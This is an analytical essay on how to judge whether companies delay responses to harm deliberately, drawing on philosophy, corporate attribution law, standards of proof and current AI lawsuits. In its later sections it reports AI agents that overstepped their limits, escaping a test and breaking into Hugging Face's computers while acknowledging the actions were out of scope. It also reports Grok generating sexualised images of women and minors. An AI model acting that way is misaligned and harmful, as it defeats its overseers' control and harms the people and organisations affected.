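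People also blame the AI system itself, which can take attention away from the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories about accidental harm, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. In at least one story, 36 percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system.

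When the AI was removed, the victim or user took on some of its share of the blame in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it. Often this was only because everybody's share had grown in proportion. After allowing for that, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgements. One juror had first given the company 40 percent of the fault, the AI 15 percent and the victim 10 percent. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30 percent and the victim's rose to 25 percent.

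These stories were about accidents, so the study doesn't measure how people judge intent. But it suggests that a company may benefit when the public treats its product as a separate culprit.

### The apology that a user ordered

Many news organisations treated Grok as a culprit separate from xAI, and also as the company's spokesman. In early January they reported that it had apologised for a picture, posted on 28 December, of two girls in sexualised clothing. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user had told the chatbot to "write a heartfelt apology note", and most of the coverage left this out. The resulting text expressed deep regret, called the picture "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

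Another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok wrote one that dismissed the picture as "just pixels" and told critics to log off. Other users had the apology rewritten in the style of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. Grok wrote both the apology and the non-apology at users' request, so neither shows whether xAI was sorry.

The headlines barely hinted at this. CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that "improvements were being made". *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, says Newsweek's headline presented Grok as apologising. It argues that such headlines lead readers to believe that somebody at xAI had identified the problem and was dealing with it.

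This error puts two false entries in a timeline of the delay. It places the company's acknowledgement of the problem before X's first official statement on 3 January, which contained no apology for what Grok could do. It also suggests that a repair had begun, yet on the following Tuesday WIRED counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimwear or various states of undress in under five minutes, as Techdirt notes.

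The mistake can also hurt the company. The apology mentioned possible violations of American law on child abuse material, and a critic could quote this as a confession. It has no value as one, because nobody with authority at xAI wrote it.

Rejecting the apology doesn't prove that xAI was doing nothing, since engineers may have been working on a fix while the company stayed silent. The company's reply to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies", also reveals little about these pictures. It was an automatic response that would have gone out whatever reporters asked about, so it shows contempt for reporters in general.

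Some chatbot output comes from the company. Grok's message telling users they could subscribe to unlock image editing was probably xAI's own wording, because it appeared when people who hadn't paid tried to use the feature. A simple way to test whether an answer reflects the company's view is to ask the chatbot to say the opposite. If it complies, the first answer only shows what the user requested.

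### When Hanlon's razor fails

Hanlon's razor is the maxim about preferring stupidity to malice as an explanation. It is named after Robert Hanlon, who contributed it to a 1980 book of jokes about Murphy's law. The maxim helps correct the biases that make harm look intended. It rests on a claim about base rates, that blunders are much more common than plots, so a blunder is the better first guess.

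Hanlon's razor, the advice not to assume malice when incompetence is an adequate explanation, works well as a first guess. In the invented example of the voice-cloning company's ten-day delay, slowness was the most likely explanation until the internal warning leaked. Someone applying the razor strictly might have stopped looking before then, because understaffing was an adequate explanation. It matters more whether another explanation fits the evidence better.

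Hanlon's razor also offers only two explanations, stupidity and malice. It leaves out the possibility that people knowingly accepted a harm in exchange for something else they wanted, which seems to fit the people in charge of Grok better than either.

Hanlon's razor, the advice to assume error rather than malice, is least reliable where a company benefits from not knowing about a problem, as it does when a reporting deadline starts only once the company discovers an incident. The mistakes that remain in such cases tend to favour the company. Suppose half of a company's billing mistakes overcharge customers and half undercharge them. The company will probably find and fix the undercharging first, because that loses money. A year later, most of the remaining mistakes will be in its favour, although nobody planned any of them.

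A pattern of profitable mistakes is evidence that the company has been selective about which mistakes it fixes, but it doesn't prove that the company planned them. Anyone judging intent also needs to compare them with the mistakes that lost the company money, which outsiders seldom hear about because customers rarely complain about being undercharged.

Finally, companies can exploit Hanlon's razor. If observers always accept incompetence as an explanation, a company that wants to delay only has to look incompetent. Volkswagen did roughly this when it blamed technical faults for its cars' emissions. A company that seems unable to control its products may lose customers and can still be liable for negligence, but that may be much better for it than admitting fraud.

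### What a system does and what people want from it

People make the opposite error when they use the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" to prove bad intentions. Stafford Beer, who coined it, wanted people studying an organisation to set aside what its managers said it was for and watch how it behaved. In a 2001 speech at the University of Valladolid, he said that the slogan stood for "bald fact", which he considered a better place to start than moral judgements or assumptions about good intentions. Using it this way brings back the guesswork about motives that he wanted to avoid.

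Scott Alexander criticised the popular claim that the purpose of a system is what it does in a 2025 post titled *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. One of his counterexamples was the Ukrainian army, whose purpose, by that reasoning, would be a years-long stalemate with Russia. An army's results depend on what the other side does and on its supply of shells, as well as on what its generals want.

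One defence is that nobody means the slogan so literally, and that it is a warning not to excuse a system by its official aims when it keeps failing to achieve them. Beer himself made that point. The warning is sensible, but it only gives us reason to distrust the official purpose. We can't infer from it what the real purpose is, or whether there is one.

Another defence leaves out intentions, so it doesn't show what a particular manager wanted in a particular week, which is what a charge of deliberate delay is about. It starts from the fact that organisations tend to keep the arrangements that benefit them and change the ones that don't, as with the billing mistakes. After some years, a slow complaints department may serve the company's interests so well that it seems natural to call this its purpose, much as biologists say that the purpose of a heart is to pump blood. This may describe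 the incentives well and be a good reason to change them.

The purpose people infer from Grok's output also depends on when they look. The share of its pictures that showed people in minimal clothing fell steeply in the first half of January. xAI's aims probably stayed much the same while governments made the pictures riskier for the company to allow, but the slogan, taken literally, implies that Grok's purpose changed completely in two weeks.

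### Is it better to presume good faith?

*Assume Bad Faith* (2023), an essay by Zack M. Davis on the forum LessWrong, argues against assuming good faith, which Wikipedia asks of its editors and many people consider the decent way to treat a company too. Davis defines bad faith as giving reasons that are not the real ones, which is different from wishing anybody harm. A soldier in uniform who shoots at the enemy is acting in good faith, but one who waves a white flag first is not. Davis thinks hidden motives are so common in everyday life that assuming good faith will usually be wrong.

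Volkswagen acted in bad faith in Davis's sense, because it pretended to look for a fault it had created itself. Musk, by contrast, has been fairly open about wanting Grok to allow more sexual content than its rivals, so he may be acting in good faith on that point, whatever one thinks of the policy.

Presuming bad faith could make people see plots everywhere, since they already see intention so readily, and could discourage companies from publishing the embarrassing details that outsiders depend on. But Davis's advice is closer to treating mixed motives as normal and examining what people say on its merits than to accusing everyone. For example, OpenAI's claim that its leaders didn't understand the message board needs the same checking whether or not it is sincere.

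### Checks before making an accusation

Taking time to judge intent seems to reduce mistakes. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, found that more deliberative reasoning and taking longer to answer both reduced the bias towards calling bad side effects intentional.

1. Replace "deliberate" with one of the five explanations, and see whether the accusation still sounds right.
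2. List the good effects of the company's decision alongside the bad ones. If only the bad ones seem intended, find the evidence for the difference.
3. Give somebody who doesn't know the outcome only the information that staff had on the day, and ask what they would have done.
4. Separate what the company did on purpose from what happened as a result.
5. Trace every admission to a person with the authority to make it. A chatbot doesn't count.
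6. Look for mistakes that cost the company money, and compare how quickly it fixed those.

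## Whose intention counts as the company's

A company can be slow to respond even if nobody in it decided to wait. Suppose the voice-cloning company has a third incident, in which fraudsters use its tool to imitate lawyers and demand money. On 1 June the safety team confirms the fraud and requests a fix that would take one day. Only the product team can make the change. It ranks requests by how many new users each should bring, because in January the chief executive set a target of 20 percent more users by July. The fix would bring none, so the request goes to the bottom of the list, and nobody there opens it. The chief executive never hears about the fraud. The company blocks it on 29 June, after a newspaper calls.

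The people who knew about the fraud wanted to stop it but couldn't, and nobody with the power to stop it knew. The chief executive set the target that caused the delay but didn't know that anything was waiting. Whether the company delayed knowingly or deliberately therefore depends on how we derive its state of mind from these people's. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions at all. Courts use attribution rules, which settle whose acts, knowledge or purposes count as the company's own.

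### Can a company have intentions of its own?

The philosopher Peter French argued in a 1979 paper, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, that a company can have intentions of its own. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which position and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. If managers follow the procedure and the decision fits the company's policies, the company has decided, and for its own reasons. This is true even if a manager voted for the decision only to get a bonus.

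By this account the company intended to put growth first, since the chief executive set the target and the product team followed it. The delay is a harder case because no manager ever put it through any procedure. French later added the principle that if a company learns its conduct caused harm and carries on as before, we may treat it as having intended the harm the first time. So if the company still ranks requests by growth in August, French could call the June delay intentional. This goes too far, because keeping the ranking can't change what anyone was aiming at in June, though it is some evidence that managers never minded such delays.

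Christian List and Philip Pettit made a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011), based on how groups vote. Suppose the request had gone to a committee of three, and company policy was to keep the tool running during a fraud only if the fraud was rare and switching the tool off would seriously hurt honest customers.

| | Is the fraud rare? | Would switching off seriously hurt honest customers? | Keep the tool running? |
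|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee decides everything by majority vote, it contradicts itself. It accepts both conditions and agrees that together they justify keeping the tool running, but votes to switch it off. To avoid this, it could vote only on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow. The tool then stays on, although two of the three members want it off. If there were a third condition, such as a fix coming soon, and each member doubted a different one, the tool could stay on even though all three wanted it off.

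List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee that a group's views will be consistent. A group that insists on consistency must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so they concluded that such views belong to the group itself. An investigator who asked Ana, Ben and Chloe whether they wanted the tool on would learn what each of them wanted but would be wrong about what the committee wanted.

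Sceptics reply that only people have intentions. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an intention belongs to whoever forms it and acts on it, and that a company has no mind or body to do either. *Seeing the elephant* describes a related "aggregate" view, that a company is just the sum of its parts. A sceptic would point out that Ana, Ben and Chloe each chose to follow the policy and could have objected when they saw where it led. Velasquez also worried that blaming the company lets such people avoid responsibility.

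List and Pettit accept that a group's views depend on what its members think and do, so part of this dispute is about what to call the result. But the dispute also affects where an investigator looks. An investigator who looks for a person with a motive for the June delay will find nobody, and may conclude that the delay was bad luck. The growth ranking explains the delay much better, though the sceptic is right that somebody chose that ranking.

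### Employees and the directing mind

American federal courts hold a company liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job, if the employee acts at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this approach for crimes in 1909 (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). Under this rule, Joe Sullivan's purpose in hiding Uber's 2016 data breach was very probably Uber's purpose too, because he was acting as its security chief and protecting the company as well as himself.

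Under the rule, the company knew about the June fraud from the first day, because its safety team did. But no single employee both knew about the fraud and could have made the fix, so there was nobody whose deliberate delay, or even knowing trade-off, could count as the company's.

English courts have traditionally treated only the intentions of the people at the top, the company's "directing mind and will", as the company's own. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the shop manager was too junior to be its directing mind. Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in 2023, so that a senior manager's offence can count as the company's.

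If only the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's, the company in the June story didn't know about the fraud. If the head of safety is senior enough to count, the company knew, but the head of safety wanted the fix. The answer would change if the chief executive had suspected widespread fraud and told staff not to pass abuse reports up to senior management. That would be wilful blindness by the chief executive, and it would count as the company's.

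Counting only the intentions of top leaders works well for a family firm, where the owner knows most of what happens. In a large company, it rewards leaders for being out of touch. OpenAI's statement that its leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' message board would be a good defence under this rule but a poor one under the American rule, because a group of responders had identified the board on 27 June.

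### Adding up what everybody knows

The doctrine of collective knowledge lets a court combine what different employees know. Its best-known source is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew large sums at one branch using several cheques, each for less than $10,000, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. The bank did not report the withdrawals.

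The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved and called such an instruction necessary for a large company with a "compartmentalized structure", according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a review of the doctrine by the law firm Covington.

If we add together what everyone at the voice-cloning company knew in June, the company would know about the fraud, the one-day fix, and the growth ranking that kept the two from being connected. A single manager who knew all this and did nothing would be knowingly making a trade-off. But nobody knew all of it, and adding together what different people knew can't produce a wish to wait.

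Critics say the doctrine turns carelessness into guilt. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called the broadest version "a frightening bedtime story" in 1997, according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article on corporate crime. In the article's example, a company that filed false returns in good faith could still be guilty under that version because the one employee who knew about the error was off sick. Hagemann and Grinstein pointed out that the bank's tellers may have known they were committing a crime. They read the case as letting a court add up what employees know only where there was wilful blindness. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes other critics who say the decision allows prosecutions for acts that were only negligent or reckless. Covington adds that courts are far from unanimous in accepting the doctrine.

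The critics have a strong point about June. The company lacked a quick way for the safety team to reach the product team, and calling this "knowledge" makes a badly designed process sound like a choice. LexPlug's summary mentions another basis for finding a guilty mind, "flagrant organizational indifference" to a legal duty, which fits the facts better. If the company had a duty to act, a ranking that never makes room for safety requests could be a fair example.

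The best argument for collective knowledge, which adds up what employees know, is that it removes a company's incentive to keep them ignorant. *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, an article by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, explains that a company has this incentive if it is guilty only when one employee knows too much. Diamantis (2019) still considers the doctrine crude, and would judge a company partly by how it manages information and partly by how its peers would have interpreted the same facts. By that standard, the company knew about the fraud in June if similar companies would have got a confirmed report to the people who could stop it.

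### Intention found in a company's systems

The Australian law professor Elise Bant looks for a company's intention in how the company works, rather than in what any individual is thinking. She calls this theory Systems Intentionality and explains it in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) with the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe plainly means to bake a cake, whatever the assistant beating the eggs is thinking. If pancakes come out, the cook may claim a mistake. But if pancakes come out every time and the cook corrects nothing, we should conclude that the cook meant to make them.

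A company's recipes are its routines, default settings, bonus schemes and ways of handling complaints. Bant counts what a company does, even where its written policy differs. She also counts the steps it leaves out and the faults it fails to correct. A company that claims its system went wrong has to prove it.

Two judges used this reasoning in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas for up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and students who were still enrolled on a certain date owed it that money plus a 20 percent charge. Recruiting agents earned a commission on those students, so they had a reason to sign up people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course.

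The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned applicants without the agent present, and it withdrew students who had not engaged with the course early enough that they owed nothing. In September 2015, with enrolments falling and agents complaining, the college stopped withdrawing such students and let agents sit in on the calls. Its monthly revenue rose from about $326,000 in August to $18.9 million in December. Of roughly 6,000 students who enrolled after the change and incurred a debt, 86.5 percent never opened the online learning system.

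The college said it had not intended its agents to misbehave. Justice Edelman accepted that it had not wanted the misbehaviour for its own sake, but held that people also intend the means they choose. Someone who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. The college's means of raising revenue was to keep students whom the safeguards would have removed. He added that the regulator did not have to show that any individual had chosen this means.

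Edelman distinguishes intending a result from merely foreseeing it, though he accepts that foresight can help to prove intention. His distinction matches the one between a deliberate delay and a knowing trade-off. The voice-cloning company did not need the delay to grow, because its target had nothing to do with the fraudsters. The delay was a side effect of the ranking, so on Edelman's definition the company did not intend it. If the product team had instead abolished an urgent route for safety requests because blocking fraudsters reduced the user count, the case would look much more like the college's.

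Productivity Partners is also an easier case than the June delay because identifiable people made the decision. Blake Wills, an executive at the parent company, knew about the risks and oversaw the changes, and the High Court held him liable too. This partly answers Velasquez's concern that blaming a company excuses the individuals in it, since the judges who found an intention in the college's system also found Wills liable.

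It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, in the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, predicts that it will affect virtually every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including through AI. But the case was about unconscionable conduct under consumer law. Cheong, who compares the decision with English law, says two more judges supported the reasoning of Justice Gordon, the other judge who took this approach. Bant herself says only that they arguably did.

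Bant and Edelman also disagree about which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant thinks this could let a company deny a longstanding practice because its leaders never noticed it. But her wider version can make chaos look like a plan. General Motors' committees, for example, spent years agreeing to actions and not taking them. This was a stable pattern that nobody corrected, but neglect explains much of it better than intention does. Edelman's test is a useful safeguard here because it requires that the pattern served some end.

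The confusion at X over whom to contact at xAI presents the same difficulty. Bant argues that companies in a group can operate as one system, and she would treat a missing step as possible evidence of what the group wanted. The missing step could equally result from a hurried merger. It would be much more convincing as evidence of intention if managers had received repeated complaints about the missing contact and still named nobody.

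The table applies each rule to the June delay.

| Rule | Did the company know? | Did it delay deliberately? | What would make the delay deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of employees | Yes, from 1 June | No | A product manager opened the request and held it back to keep the fraudsters' accounts in the user count |
| Directing mind | No | No | The chief executive did the same |
| Collective knowledge | Yes, including that a fix would take a day | No | Nothing that only adds to the pool of facts |
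| Systems | It knew that safety requests would wait | Not on Edelman's test, and hardly on Bant's after one incident | The company designed the ranking to keep the fraudsters' accounts, or on Bant's view perhaps left it alone after several frauds |

The delay was not deliberate under any of the rules, but whether the company knew depends on the rule. The claim that "the company knew for four weeks" is true under three of them, if it is enough to know that such requests would wait, and false under the directing-mind rule. A critic could avoid the problem by writing that the safety team knew for four weeks and the chief executive did not. Accusing a named person requires evidence about that person but no attribution rule.

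### Reading purpose from what a model optimises

Some scholars would look for a developer's purpose in its model. Before training begins, the developer has to choose an objective function, a formula that scores the model's results. Training then adjusts the model to improve its score. Hilbert calls the choice of objective function the founding intentional act and starts tracing responsibility from there.

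Mukherjee and Chang propose using a model's observable features as evidence. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety features for the care that people took. They want courts to examine the human choices behind the model, which its independence can otherwise hide, without treating the model as a legal person.

Most objectives are too general to reveal a harmful purpose. A developer that trains a chatbot to maximise engagement wants people to keep using it, which is different from wanting them to use it to undress strangers. Hilbert's own analogy, which compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, supports this objection. The maker of a die that can land only one way intends the result, but the maker of a fair die chooses only the range of possible results. If a roll is harmful, the maker of the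 fair die is reckless or negligent, depending on how foreseeable it was.

If an engagement objective is the only evidence of what the developer intended at launch, it shows recklessness at most. A developer that later leaves known abuse in place also has knowledge, but the abuse is part of its purpose only if it is a means to engagement. Captain Cook College relied on the students its safeguards would have removed, but a chatbot can hold people's attention in many harmless ways. Showing that abuse was the means would require more specific evidence, such as engineers measuring how much use came from the abuse and then training the model to produce more of it.

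Business targets are also easily mistaken for training objectives. Musk's enthusiasm for "user active seconds", for example, doesn't show that engineers trained Grok to increase the figure. The instructions that xAI wrote for Grok are better evidence of purpose, because people chose the words. Bant similarly argues that the default settings of automated systems reveal what a company prefers. This reasoning works well for filters and written instructions but less well for behavior that a model learned in training, which its developers may not have expected.

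Even a clear goal for an AI system does little to explain a developer's slow response to an incident, because the developer chose the goal before the incident began. Hilbert argues that operators are more responsible for what an AI system does when they give it a goal such as scoring well on a test. That may be right about the Hugging Face break-in, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

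The rule a company uses to rank its work is the closest thing to an objective function for a delay. The voice-cloning company's rule was to start with whatever brought the most users. An investigator could check this in the product team's list of requests, which would show when each request arrived, how the team ranked it and when somebody first opened it.

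## What courts and regulators require as proof

The amount of proof required depends on whether the accuser wants documents, compensation, a fine or a punishment. California's attorney general needed hardly any evidence to start investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, while a prosecutor seeking a criminal conviction over it would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The requirements for compensation and fines fall between these two.

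The accuser must also prove any state of mind the law requires, but many claims don't require one. Complaints therefore often contain accusations much worse than anything the accuser has to prove.

### From opening an inquiry to a conviction

The table gives the main American standards, from the least demanding to the most.

| Purpose | What the accuser needs |
|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry and demanding documents | Suspicion, or just a wish to check that the company is obeying the law |
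| Getting an ordinary federal lawsuit past a request to dismiss it | Facts that would make the claim plausible if they were true |
| Charging somebody with a crime | Probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person did it |
| Getting a securities fraud lawsuit past a request to dismiss it | Facts that, if true, would make guilt at least as convincing as innocence |
| Winning a civil case | Proof that the claim is more likely true than not |
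| Winning punitive damages in California | Clear and convincing evidence, meaning that guilt is highly probable |
| Convicting somebody of a crime | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

The Supreme Court set the rule for regulators' inquiries in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), though companies can still object to demands that are too broad.

Only the ordinary civil standard of proof corresponds to an obvious probability, just over 50 percent. When the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, they put clear and convincing evidence at about 75 percent on average, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 percent.

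In the invented bank-manager fraud example, the final probabilities were 55 percent for deliberate delay, 43 percent for a knowing trade-off and 1 percent for slowness. A jury that accepted these figures could find that the company delayed on purpose in an ordinary civil case, but not in one that required clear and convincing evidence. If the plaintiff had to prove only that the company knew about the harm and chose to leave it, deliberate delay and the trade-off would both count, with a combined probability of almost 99 percent, so the choice of claim can matter more than another incriminating email.

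A court can also dismiss a claim before examining the evidence. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI "knowingly" obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had done so.

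### Time to investigate before speaking

The American ruling most relevant to slow responses is *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. In July 2004 the medical company Baxter announced that it would correct several years of accounts because of fraud at its Brazilian subsidiary. Investors sued, alleging that senior managers had known about the fraud by May and kept quiet.

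The judges rejected the claim. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "taking the time necessary to get things right is both proper and lawful." Managers may investigate for a reasonable time before telling the full story, as long as they do not lie.

Baxter's duty was to its shareholders, and American securities law mostly requires companies to report to shareholders at fixed intervals, not continuously. The Baxter ruling doesn't settle how soon a company must warn people its product is harming, and it doesn't excuse missing a specific legal deadline. Carmakers had five working days to report a safety defect, so General Motors could not have used the ruling to excuse 20 months of silence about its ignition switch.

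Easterbrook's reasoning would easily cover the two days between the alert of 19 July and OpenAI's public announcement. It doesn't help us judge the decision on 27 June, which was about whether OpenAI's staff should stop a test, not what they should tell anyone.

Easterbrook also wrote that courts must discount confidential witnesses, usually steeply, because nobody can check whether they have a grudge or even exist. The investors had relied on five such witnesses. About six months later, the same court accepted anonymous sources in a different case because the investors in that case had described the sources' jobs well enough to show how they could have known what they claimed. Most of the Washington Post's sources on xAI were also anonymous, although its reporters knew who they were and obtained some documents.

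That case was *Tellabs v. Makor*, which had already been to the Supreme Court. Investors alleged that the chief executive of Tellabs, a network equipment maker, had assured them that demand for its main product was strong when it was falling. Investors suing for securities fraud must allege facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, a guilty state of mind that in these cases usually means an intent to deceive or severe recklessness.

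The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that, when all the facts investors allege are taken together, the inference of guilt must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors don't have to show a motive of personal gain, though one can weigh heavily in their favour.

At this stage, the investors' case can continue if the guilty explanation is at least as convincing as the innocent one. To win at trial, they must prove that guilt is more likely than not. Justice Scalia thought that equally convincing explanations should not be enough even for the case to continue. If a jade falcon vanished from a room that only two people could enter, he wrote, nobody would say there was a strong inference that one of them in particular was the thief.

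Comparing explanations in this way is sensible, but the result can depend on a small assumption. In the bank-manager example, deliberate delay was a stronger explanation than the trade-off until we assumed that executives who delay on purpose avoid saying so in writing. If a court treated the trade-off as the innocent explanation, whether the lawsuit continued would depend on that assumption.

Both rulings apply only to claims that a company misled its investors, so California doesn't have to meet the standard set by either one in its case against OpenAI. The rulings will matter more to AI developers that sell shares to the public.

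### What showed wilful blindness in the deep fryer case

*Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which set the two requirements for wilful blindness, concerned a deep fryer whose design SEB, a French company, had patented in the United States. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired an American lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning that it was a copy, and the lawyer found no infringement.

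A lower court had ruled that it was enough for Pentalpha to disregard a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court considered this standard too weak, but decided that the jury had enough evidence of wilful blindness. Pentalpha had copied a fryer sold abroad, knowing that such products usually carry no American patent markings, and did not tell its own lawyer about the copying. It is hard to see why it would have withheld this except to get a favourable opinion.

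A developer would resemble Pentalpha if it hired outside evaluators to find out whether its agents could escape from a test, but did not tell them that agents had already escaped. Failing to run a monitor is much weaker evidence of wilful blindness. OpenAI did not run its monitors on its agents' reasoning during the July tests, but this would be wilful blindness only if somebody suspected what the monitors would find and kept them off for that reason.

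### California's rule for punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant. To win them under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Malice can mean either conduct intended to injure somebody or despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety.

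Conscious disregard is close to recklessness, so a knowing trade-off can be enough if the conduct was despicable. Nobody has to prove that the company wanted the harm or the delay. In 1981, a California appeals court rejected Ford's argument in the best-known Pinto case that malice required a wish to injure, and upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Lawmakers have since made the rule stricter by requiring "despicable" conduct and clear and convincing evidence.

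The rule also requires that an officer, a director or a "managing agent" (somebody who helps to set company policy) acted with malice, or authorised or approved the conduct. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June were probably too junior to qualify. Elon Musk would clearly be senior enough in a case about Grok, so evidence of what he personally knew in the first week of January could greatly help the people suing.

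### Why negligence is enough for European fines

European regulators can often fine a company without deciding whether it was careless or acted on purpose. In the leading case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), Berlin's data protection authority had fined a large German landlord about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A German court dropped the case because the authority had not identified a responsible person within the company.

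The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authority had to show that the company had broken the GDPR intentionally or negligently. A company does so if it could not have been unaware of the nature of its conduct, whether or not it realised it was breaking the law. The authority did not have to identify any individual or show that management knew about the breach.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers large online platforms, and Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers developers of general-purpose models, also allow fines for "intentional or negligent" breaches. The table gives the maximum fines, with percentages based on worldwide annual turnover. Where there are two figures, the higher one applies.

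| Law | For a slow or inadequate response | For withholding information from the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 2% or €10 million for reporting a data breach late | 4% or €20 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | 1% |
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |

When authorities set the size of a fine, the GDPR requires them to consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent. An authority might therefore first establish that a company was at least careless in reporting a breach late, and look for evidence of deliberate delay only to justify a larger fine.

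The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026. It could not have imposed fines under Article 101 of the AI Act for X's response that month, because that power began only in August.

### What the AI lawsuits allege

The lawsuits against AI developers allege states of mind ranging from carelessness to intent. No case in the table had reached a verdict as of its latest reported step, so the third column contains only allegations. LASST is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit.

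| Case | Filed | Worst state of mind alleged | Least that could be enough to win on one of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | November 2026 | OpenAI knowingly developed models without adequate safeguards | No state of mind (unfair competition) |
| LASST v. OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI knowingly caused access to Hugging Face's computers | Knowledge |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Sam Altman's conduct was reckless and wilful | No state of mind (strict liability) |
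| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Intentional misconduct, according to the family's lawyers | No state of mind (strict liability) |
| St. Clair v. xAI | January 2026 | xAI retaliated against her for complaining | No state of mind (defective design) |

Everyone except LASST alleges a worse state of mind than they need to. They have good reason to, since proving it can bring punitive damages or higher penalties, and it makes a stronger impression on a jury and in the press.

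**California v. OpenAI.** Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. These are different accusations, because staff who ignored a sign had noticed it and may have been reckless, while staff who missed it were negligent at most. The complaint's introduction does not accuse OpenAI of delaying to gain something.

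California probably won't have to prove intent in its case against OpenAI, because its unfair competition law doesn't generally require it. However, a judge who sets the penalty must consider how wilful the misconduct was. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

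Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, and what the company knew may matter more for that claim. When California counties and cities sued paint companies over lead paint, an appeal court in 2017 required proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. If judges apply the same requirement to OpenAI, the alert of 27 June and the sightings in late May could be among the most important evidence in the case.

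The complaint also contains what it presents as an admission. California's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had told them it had "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI used those words, this is strong evidence that the later escapes were foreseeable. If OpenAI provided a list of incidents of all sizes and the state chose the phrase "lost control", the evidence is much weaker. The dates of the incidents also matter, because those after July cannot show what OpenAI knew in June.

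An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson listed what the company had done since the break-in, such as publishing two reports and notifying affected organisations. The list addresses the charge of secrecy, but not who knew what before July. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested either side's account.

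LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a California computer crime law that applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes such access. OpenAI's knowledge therefore matters more in this case than in the others.

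LASST also relies on a law in force since January 2026, which stops developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But removing that defence doesn't prove knowledge. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. LASST quotes reasoning in which some agents recognised that their actions were "out of scope and unethical", so a judge may have to decide whether an agent's "knowledge" can count as its developer's.

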